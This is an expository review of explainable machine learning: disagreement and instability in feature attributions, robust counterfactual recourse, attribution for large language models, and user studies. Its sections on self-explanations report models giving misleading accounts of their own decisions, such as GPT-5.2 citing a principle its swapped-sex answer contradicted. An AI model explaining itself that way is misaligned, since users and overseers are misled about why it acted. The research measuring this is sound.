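Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their measures of disagreement on interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Asked what counts as a disagreement, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 opposite signs and 18 a different order among the top features. Sixteen also checked particular pairs, such as whether salary ranked above credit score. Twenty-four said raw scores from different methods are not comparable, so the measures ignore the size of the scores.

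For the refused loan applicant, for example, the gradient is 0.5 for income and −1 for debt, while interventional SHAP gives −5 and −2.

| Measure | Definition | Gradient compared with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 for k = 2 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 for k = 2 |
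| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones, −1 for opposite ones | −1 |

Both methods describe the loan model correctly, but they agree on little except the sign of debt. A sixth measure requires the same position and sign. Many other studies use the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two top-five lists that share three features have a feature agreement of 0.6 and a Jaccard index of 3/7, or 0.43. For highlighted areas of an image, the same ratio is called intersection over union (IoU).

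### Disagreement between methods

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used the German credit records, news articles, photographs, and records of 4,937 criminal defendants with ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. For methods that rely on sampling, they drew enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so chance accounts for little of what they found.

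For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant. Feature agreement was higher, but it compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and lists drawn at random average 0.71. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of the image. The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

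*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compared five kinds of heatmap on three networks that detect tumour tissue and found partial agreement. Pairs of heatmaps had average Dice scores between 0.52 and 0.71, where the Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how much of the image each heatmap highlighted, because two random masks that each cover half of an image would score about 0.5.

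The best method depended on the test. GradCAM++, a refinement of GradCAM, matched pathologists' markings best, with an IoU of 0.52 on one network compared with 0.46 for SHAP. SHAP did best when da Silva masked the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the predicted probability fell (0.61 on average, compared with 0.57 for GradCAM++). The paper gives a p-value of 0.12 for the difference in IoU, which is hard to reconcile with its narrow, non-overlapping confidence intervals. da Silva suggests placing more trust in areas that at least two methods highlight. This is a reasonable filter, but it can't detect errors that the methods share.

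Sarpong and Commey argue that two attributions can differ without either being wrong, because they make different comparisons. Krishna and colleagues' results partly support this. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity, consistently agreed. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which both account for the feature's own value, also consistently agreed. Pairs that mixed the two kinds disagreed strongly.

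This defence only helps readers who know which question each method answers, and practitioners don't seem to choose on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers five pairs of explanations each and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of its conflicts with other methods, and gradient times input in 7.0%. For a third of the reasons they gave, they cited the method's theory or publication date. For about another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a risky criterion because an accurate explanation of a flawed model should look wrong. For another 23%, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

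Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, therefore refers to 12 people.

### Random seeds

If the method, model, case and baseline all stay the same, the question is the same, so any difference in the answer is an error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that confidently refuses a loan. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest.

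That example is extreme. The researchers ran Kernel SHAP five times per case, each time with 100 different background rows. For the same type of network on the German credit records, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in about 96% of runs. On a larger set of 45,000 credit records, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in only 70% of runs, and the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. The larger set has only ten features, so the program could include every subset of them, and the variation probably came from the choice of background rows.

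The scores themselves hardly changed between runs. On a measure based on their size, almost no pair of runs differed by more than the reference level Hwang and colleagues had set. The order probably changed because several features had nearly equal scores. If so, it would be more accurate to call them tied than to rank them. On the larger credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

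LIME has the same problem because it makes its altered copies at random. *S-LIME* (2021) describes 100 runs on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies per run. Only three features were consistently in the top five. The results were worse for a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours (600 features). The Jaccard index of the top five averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two runs typically shared only one or two features. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a patient's temperature at 11 o'clock and at 12 o'clock count as separate features.

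*S-LIME* addresses this by testing, before it adds each feature to the list, whether that feature leads the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. If not, the program makes more copies. With up to 100,000 copies, the index rose to 1.0 for the first patient and 0.78 for the second. LIME is more stable to begin with in some applications. *Automated leukemia detection from microscopic images using deep transfer learning* reports average indices of 0.77 to 0.82 for LIME across seeds on three image classifiers.

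Exact methods avoid this variation between runs. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got identical scores. Where only sampling is feasible, Hwang and colleagues recommend running it several times and reporting the spread. This multiplies the computing time, and a single run over 9,000 cases from the larger credit dataset took them about 24 hours on one GPU.

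### Small changes to the input

Two people with nearly identical applications might expect nearly identical explanations. Sarpong and Commey write this requirement as

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

where φ is the list of attributions and L is a fixed number. The attributions may change by no more than L times the distance between the two inputs. Plain gradients fail this requirement in practice, which is one of the main reasons for the averaging in SmoothGrad. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with early work in 2018 on a similar lack of robustness in LIME. Krishna and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues' 2019 work on neural networks as further evidence that explanations can be unstable. They also cite evidence that people can manipulate explanations deliberately.

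A sudden change is not always a fault in the explanation. Suppose the bank stops giving credit for income above 40:

score = 0.5 × min(income, 40) − debt

The gradient for income is 0.5 for an applicant who earns 39.9 and 0 for one who earns 40.1, though with equal debts their scores differ by only 0.05. The jump is accurate because earning more no longer helps the second applicant. With a baseline income of 0, Integrated Gradients gives income 19.95 for the first applicant and 20 for the second. These attributions are stable, but they don't show that earning more would help only the first applicant. Making attributions smoother can therefore remove correct information. Similarly, continuous attributions can fail to provide recourse where the direction of change that would help an applicant switches. Instability is a fault when the model behaves the same way around both inputs, which an analyst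 can check by running the model on nearby values.

In da Silva's pathology tests, SHAP's heatmaps varied more between tissue samples with similar structure than the other methods' heatmaps did. Da Silva attributes this to SHAP's sensitivity to the reference images it uses as a baseline.

### The choice of baseline

Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant's income of 30 and debt of 10 both lower the score. Suppose other refused applicants earn 25 and owe 12 on average. Compared with them, the same income raises the score by 2.5 and the same debt raises it by 2. Both signs change, although the model is linear and both calculations are exact. In this case, the disagreement can be defended on the grounds that the explanations answer different questions, as long as each explanation states its baseline.

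Analysts can also change the baseline without meaning to. To save time, they may replace the training data with a weighted set of typical cases chosen by K-means clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs much more consistent, but the top three features often differed from those in explanations based on all the training data. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the difference exceeded their reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for 100 rows drawn at random. Someone who judged the two options by consistency alone would therefore pick K-means, even though its explanations departed more often from those based on all the training data.

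### Retraining

Thackshanaramana trained a logistic regression and four kinds of tree ensemble on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values only where all five models made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

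One test used 200 people from census data for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class. The top three features in the two models' explanations differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost's explanations consistently listed marital status, relationship and occupation, whereas those for logistic regression listed education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would get a direct warning only from the logistic regression explanations. XGBoost may depend on sex too, because the relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife".

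The comparison probably overstates the effect of model type. The logistic regressions were about three percentage points less accurate than the tree ensembles. Thackshanaramana also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, which may have contributed to the gap. In a check on five datasets with LIME, the gap between the two averages was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP.

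The paper also reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different seeds and concludes that retraining explains none of the disagreement. But XGBoost training uses no randomness by default, so a new seed probably reproduced the same model. Neural networks start from random weights, and their explanations had an average rank correlation of only 0.55 with one another.

Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, found a similar effect in a network that identifies 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes with 93.1% accuracy. When networks started from different random weights, their sets of most important genes had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, so two sets of equal size shared a little over a third of their genes. The attributions were still not arbitrary, because replacing the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type damaged the predictions much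 more than replacing the genes that an untrained network ranked highest. Because there are so many genes, two networks can probably use different ones for the same purpose.

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more variation than the choice of background rows on small datasets, and less on large ones.

Even the question of which model has the more stable explanations may have no single answer. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heatmaps of chest X-rays before and after the final stage of training. They kept the 2,430 images that all three of their networks had classified correctly both times, and used two relatives of GradCAM:

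| Network | Overlap (IoU), LayerCAM | Overlap (IoU), Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim of stability must name the explanation method. It seems that such a claim must also name the measure, because in their results, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses the ranking by overlap for both methods. This may be because overlap counts every pixel above a fifth of the maximum, so two broad heatmaps can overlap well even if their peaks are in different places.

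Each of these explanations may be right about its own model. That is enough for a bank that has to explain the model it used, but not for a biologist who reads a list of important genes as a finding about cancer. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlation between the explanations of several models that make the same prediction. When this average was above 0.7, the explanation of a further model agreed 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The score has no formal guarantees and requires training several models.

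### Recommended changes after a model update

A search for the nearest counterfactual has no reason to go further than the decision threshold, so a small update to the model can undo its recommendation. Methods for robust recourse add a safety margin, and the loan example shows how its cost grows. The refused applicant can reach the threshold of 10 by cutting debt by 5. Suppose that an update raises or lowers the score at that point by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

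| Cut in debt | Extra distance | Chance of refusal after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0% | 50% |
| 6.00 | 20% | 16% |
| 6.64 | 33% | 5% |
| 7.33 | 47% | 1% |

The margin does not depend on how far the applicant was from approval. Someone who was 1 point short would have to cut debt by 2.64 instead of 1 for the same 5% risk. The margin therefore increases the required cut by the largest proportion for people who were closest to approval.

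Guaranteed robustness has to allow for the worst case. If each weight in the loan model can shift by up to 10%, that case for this applicant is

score = 0.45 × income − 1.1 × debt

The applicant must cut debt by 6.8 instead of 5, or raise income by 16.7 instead of 10, to score 10 under this model. The debt change is 36% larger and the income change 67% larger, so requiring robustness can also alter which change the search returns.

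An update can change the type of model as well as shift its weights slightly. Thackshanaramana points out that replacing a tree ensemble with a linear model could change which features a person needs to alter, and suggests studying this in future work. A bank can estimate the risk for its own models by retraining them on resampled records and checking how many of its recommended changes would still lead to approval.

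After an update, it is still true that the old model would have approved the applicant at a debt of 5, so someone contesting the original refusal can still use that counterfactual. For an applicant seeking recourse, a bank could promise to honour its recommendations for a fixed period. The applicant would then need to make only the smaller change, and the bank would bear the risk that its new model would refuse them.

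## Tests on large language models

To compute a feature attribution for a large language model, an analyst has to decide what counts as a feature, how to remove one, and which number represents the output. Unlike a bank's scoring model, which has a fixed list of features and returns one number, a large language model takes in text of any length and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

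### Scoring words and passages

Features can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Removing a single word often damages the grammar. Without "fails", "Her acting never fails to impress" becomes "Her acting never to impress". Filling the gap with a placeholder doesn't make the text more natural. The model's output for such text may not reliably indicate its output for ordinary writing. Kumar and colleagues raised this objection to the interventional rule. Removing a whole sentence usually leaves the rest readable, but the attribution can't show which words in the sentence mattered.

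For generated text, analysts usually keep the original response fixed and measure how its probability changes. If a response has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.72. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers these to 0.3 and 0.5, the probability falls to 0.15. Scoring a fixed response takes one call to the model. But this probability is for the exact wording, so it can fall even if the model would still give the same answer in other words.

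The attributions that take the least compute use the gradient of the response's probability or the model's attention weights. Both need only about one call, but they require access to the model's internals. Leave-one-out removes each feature in turn and records the change. It can miss information that appears twice, because removing only one of two sentences that contain the same fact may change nothing.

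Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapted LIME in *ContextCite*. Their program randomly removes about half the sentences from each copy of the context, then fits a linear function to the probabilities of the original response. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 calls to the model were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much. The method can also explain one statement within a longer response. It finds the sentences that led to the statement, whether or not they support it, so it can reveal a passage that the model misread.

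A linear function fails when words change each other's meaning. "Her acting never fails to impress" is positive. Without "never" it is negative, and so is "Her acting never impresses". With neither word, "Her acting impresses" is positive again. Give positive sentences a score of 1 and negative ones −1, and count each of the two words as 1 if present and −1 if absent. Then

score = never × fails

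The best linear fit to these four cases gives both words a coefficient of zero, although together they determine the score.

SPEX (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for such products. Any function that depends only on which words are present can be written as a sum of these products, each with its own coefficient. With n words there are 2ⁿ possible products, but for language models most coefficients are close to zero. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which words to mask, then decodes the model's outputs to find the large coefficients.

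In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a group of words has a large coefficient, smaller groups within it usually do too. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX masks words at random, trains trees to predict the model's outputs, and reads the coefficients from the trees. The trees did less well in a simulation without the pattern. The idealised double negative also lacks the pattern, since neither word has an effect by itself.

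### Model calls and measured faithfulness

The table gives the number of calls for a prompt of about 100 features:

| Method | Model calls | Finds interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or attention | About 1 | No |
| ContextCite (98 sentences) | 32 | No |
| Leave-one-out | 101 | No |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 | Yes |
| SPEX | 31,488 | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values by enumeration | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ | No |

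At half a second per call, ContextCite would take 16 seconds and SPEX more than four hours, though the calls can run in parallel. Butler and colleagues give a lower figure of about 20,000 calls for SPEX. Their range for ProxySPEX comes from the number of calls they used in their tests, between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n. For n = 1,000 words, that is 20,000 to 80,000 calls, while SPEX uses 43,008. The main evidence that ProxySPEX needs only a tenth as many calls as SPEX comes from film reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned images with 60 to 85 features.

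To measure faithfulness, Kang and colleagues masked random parts of each text and checked how well the attributions predicted the model's output. On their scale, 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative scores are worse than that. The results below are for texts with 64 to 127 features, and every method had the same number of calls:

| Task | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
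|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (words) | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Counting and arithmetic questions about a paragraph (words) | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Questions that draw on several articles (sentences) | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP's low scores don't mean its values are wrong. Suppose a model outputs 1 if ten particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 0.1, so adding up the values for a text with five of the words gives a prediction of 0.5, but the model outputs 0. Shapley's formula makes the values fit the complete and empty texts, but not texts with only some of the words.

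The test also favours methods designed for random masking. SPEX's score of 0.87 measures how well it predicts the model's reaction to reviews with about half their words missing, not to reworded reviews. The models, a review classifier called DistilBERT and a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, were also small.

In one test of SPEX, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley is heading away from five people and pulling the lever could only do harm. The prompt ended with a sentence about how the reader hadn't stretched and might strain a muscle. Llama 3.2 answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, although that sentence is a further reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

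### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

Language models can also explain their own answers, in what are known as self-explanations. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) says these are attractive because they don't require computing gradients or solving an optimisation problem. To get a counterfactual, the user asks the model to edit the input so that its answer would change. To test the edit, a researcher runs the model on the edited input in a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second.

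Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also tested whether the edits were as small as possible. They built three datasets small enough to run each model on every possible case. One combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education, and the model had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The other two concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers could then look up the smallest edit that changed the model's prediction.

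They measured distance by dividing each feature's change by its range and averaging the results. In the income data, for example, raising age by 8 years out of a range of 79 and leaving education alone is a distance of 0.05. They tested seven models with two requests. The first asked for any edit that would change the answer, and the second asked for the smallest such edit and explained the distance formula. The table averages their results over the seven models. "Overshoot" is how much further a successful edit went than necessary, as a percentage of the maximum distance:

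| Task | Any edit: answer changed | Any edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: answer changed | Smallest edit: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

The first request produced counterfactuals that were true but uninformative. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The second request produced mostly false counterfactuals, because the edits were too small to change the answer. Individual models succeeded between 10% and 67% of the time. The small overshoot in the last column is partly a selection effect, because tiny edits succeed mainly in cases that were already close to a different answer. On average, the models found a smallest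 successful edit 15% of the time, and none did so more than 32% of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues found that unstable answers could not explain most failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91.4% of the failed edits failed under every wording. Arithmetic errors could not explain them either, since o3 always picked the nearest of four candidates in a separate test. They also read 30 of the reasoning texts that a DeepSeek-R1 model wrote before proposing an edit. None contained an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited case, and the texts often referred to the classifier as if it were a separate system. Instructions to make such predictions raised the success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

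Success rates are much higher in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026). They asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models for minimal edits to film reviews and to short texts that might or might not imply a given statement. With the basic prompt, the largest Qwen model's edits changed its own answer 94% of the time on both tasks. But these texts have no known smallest edit, so the study judged the size of an edit only by how much of the original text remained. Turning a bad review into a good one would also change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a model can succeed on that task with little knowledge of its own decision rule.

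The trade-off between success and small edits appears here too. In one variant, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, this raised the similarity between the original and edited texts from 0.78 to 0.89, but lowered the success rate from 94% to 83%. The edits also overlapped more with the words people marked as important, so a reader who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less reliable ones.

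### Predicting a model from its explanations

A self-explanation can still be useful if it gives the reader a rough idea of how the model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this by measuring whether explanations help an observer predict the model's other answers. It used seven datasets, including medical records, staff departures and moral dilemmas. The cases were paired within each dataset, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. A model answered a yes-or-no question about one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the other case, once with the explanation and once without it.

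The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and reported the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 30% after normalisation. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalisation. Normalised gains varied widely by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

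The study calls an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve.

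Any sensible explanation of a model's answer might improve predictions, so better predictions don't prove that the model has special knowledge of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

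Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar test to compare self-explanations with feature attributions. They asked three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The attributions came from a version of SHAP for generated text, and the researchers turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

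| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Highest-scoring token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

A single word out of context didn't help the predictor, but a sentence helped more than the explanation the model gave after answering. Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning probably came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of its own answers and an average of 18.2 to predictions of the other two models' answers. In one published example, the reasoning already included the fact that the passage didn't mention the office that the second question was about, which gave the predictor the answer.

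In an earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth found that explanations helped both people and language models predict answers, but the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions.

Results were less favourable on real conversations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used one AI system to look for odd behaviour in another's responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. The researchers also trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour. On new cases, the explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident,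 specific claims that were often wrong. These cases may be harder than the tables in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because a conversation has no short list of features to choose from. In addition, the edits that had no effect were ones the investigating system had selected as promising.

### Larger and newer models

Among small models, larger ones tend to give better explanations. Kalyvas and colleagues found that each doubling of a model's size raised the success rate of its counterfactuals by about 12 percentage points. On film reviews with the basic prompt, the rate was 3% for the smallest Llama model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, larger Qwen 3 models wrote explanations more useful for prediction. The rate of highly misleading explanations fell from 15.1% for the smallest model to 7.4% for one with 32 billion parameters.

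The pattern disappears among stronger models. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash (7.8% against 5.8%). In the 2025 test of smallest edits, o3 had the highest success rate on house prices (40%), Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest on income (67%), and GPT-4.1 had the lowest on heart disease (19%).

None of these studies ran the same test on successive generations of models, so whether newer generations do better is unknown. The strict test of smallest edits included no models released after early 2025, and the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, though published in September 2026, used models from 2024. The prediction test covered the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. None of the studies tested self-explanations from models released in the second half of 2026.

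Training worked better for predictions than for written explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models on the measured results of prompt edits, and both became much better at predicting whether a new edit would change their behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the conversation. In a further test, two small models each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own, so the improvement probably came from the training examples and not from a model's access to its own workings.

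## Experiments with people, and outputs they find counter-intuitive

People interpret an explanation based on what they already believe. If it conflicts with those beliefs, they have to decide whether the model, the explanation method or their own reading is wrong.

### Where surprising outputs come from

Sometimes the explanation is accurate and the model does behave oddly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case, a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors had given these patients intensive care, and fewer of them died. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' death rate.

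In other cases, the oddity comes from the method. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, give the example of a counterfactual in which someone must reduce their age to get a loan. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine one about a house with 2.312 rooms. Both counterfactuals could be true of a model, but they come from searches that allow age to decrease and the number of rooms to be fractional.

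A search can even return a counterfactual with a lower income. The refused loan applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, would get the loan with an income of 28 and a debt of 4, because 0.5 × 28 − 4 = 10. A search that doesn't guarantee the nearest counterfactual might return this one. The model rewards higher income, so the drop in income doesn't help the applicant and results only from how the search happened to run.

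Readers may also misread the scale. If an applicant owes 5 when the average is 8, interventional SHAP gives debt an attribution of +3, because the debt is below average. Someone who thinks the plus sign means more debt would help might borrow more and lower their credit score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for more complex models, even a reader who understands the scale can't infer the effect of a change from the sign.

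A reader can't tell from the explanation alone which of these has happened. Suppose a chart gives asthma a score of −0.3 for a pneumonia patient. The model may treat asthma as protective, as Caruana's did. It may instead ignore asthma, while conditional SHAP gives asthma a score because the asthma patients in the data happen to be younger. Or the scores may refer to the chance of survival, in which case −0.3 means that asthma lowers it, as a doctor would expect.

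To tell them apart, the doctor needs to know how the score is defined and what the model predicts for the same patient without asthma. Even then, only someone who knows how the hospital treated these patients can explain why the model predicts a lower risk for them. The model may also be right and the doctor's expectation wrong, which is one reason surprise is weak evidence against a decision.

### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

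In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether professionals investigate such oddities. They used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the people who earned more than that, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the predictions spike at 38.

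Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model, five with SHAP charts and six with plots of a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate function of each feature, so the plots show exactly what the model does.

Only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt about the spike. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Better explanations of the same model would not have solved this problem, because the explanations of the spike were already accurate and participants needed to ask why the model behaved that way.

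A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same data and tools. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model's readiness highly. Some invented reasons for what they saw. One, who had the unaltered charts, accepted a positive score for widowed people, reasoning that they are likely to inherit.

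Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many of the latter mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Participants shown the GAM answered factual questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those shown SHAP. This is evidence in favour of models built to be readable, although the two groups also saw different kinds of charts.

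The survey had no group without a tool, so it could not show whether the tools helped or did harm. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added one. They asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about an income model trained on data with the same fault. Two groups had static charts and two had interactive dashboards that let them edit cases and see new predictions:

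| Group | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google's What-if Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools led people to settle for an answer that looked good enough. The team had hoped the dashboards would encourage more careful thought, but they took more effort than the static charts and did not improve accuracy.

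The design suggests a more limited conclusion. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40% on average. The groups with tools barely exceeded that, so they may have learned little from the charts or hardly tried. The group without a tool could also get explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features, and one of the optional hints contained the chart that the other groups saw automatically. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with explanations people have to look for. Having to look for them may have made people think harder.

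### Does seeing inside the model help people catch its mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied linear regression, a model simple enough to need no separate explanation method. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the model's help. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

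In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. But when they estimated the prices of ordinary apartments themselves, they stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. Both groups would have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

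The last apartment tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. The difference was small, about 0.19 standard deviations by a rough calculation from the published test statistic. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, found a difference of about 0.34.

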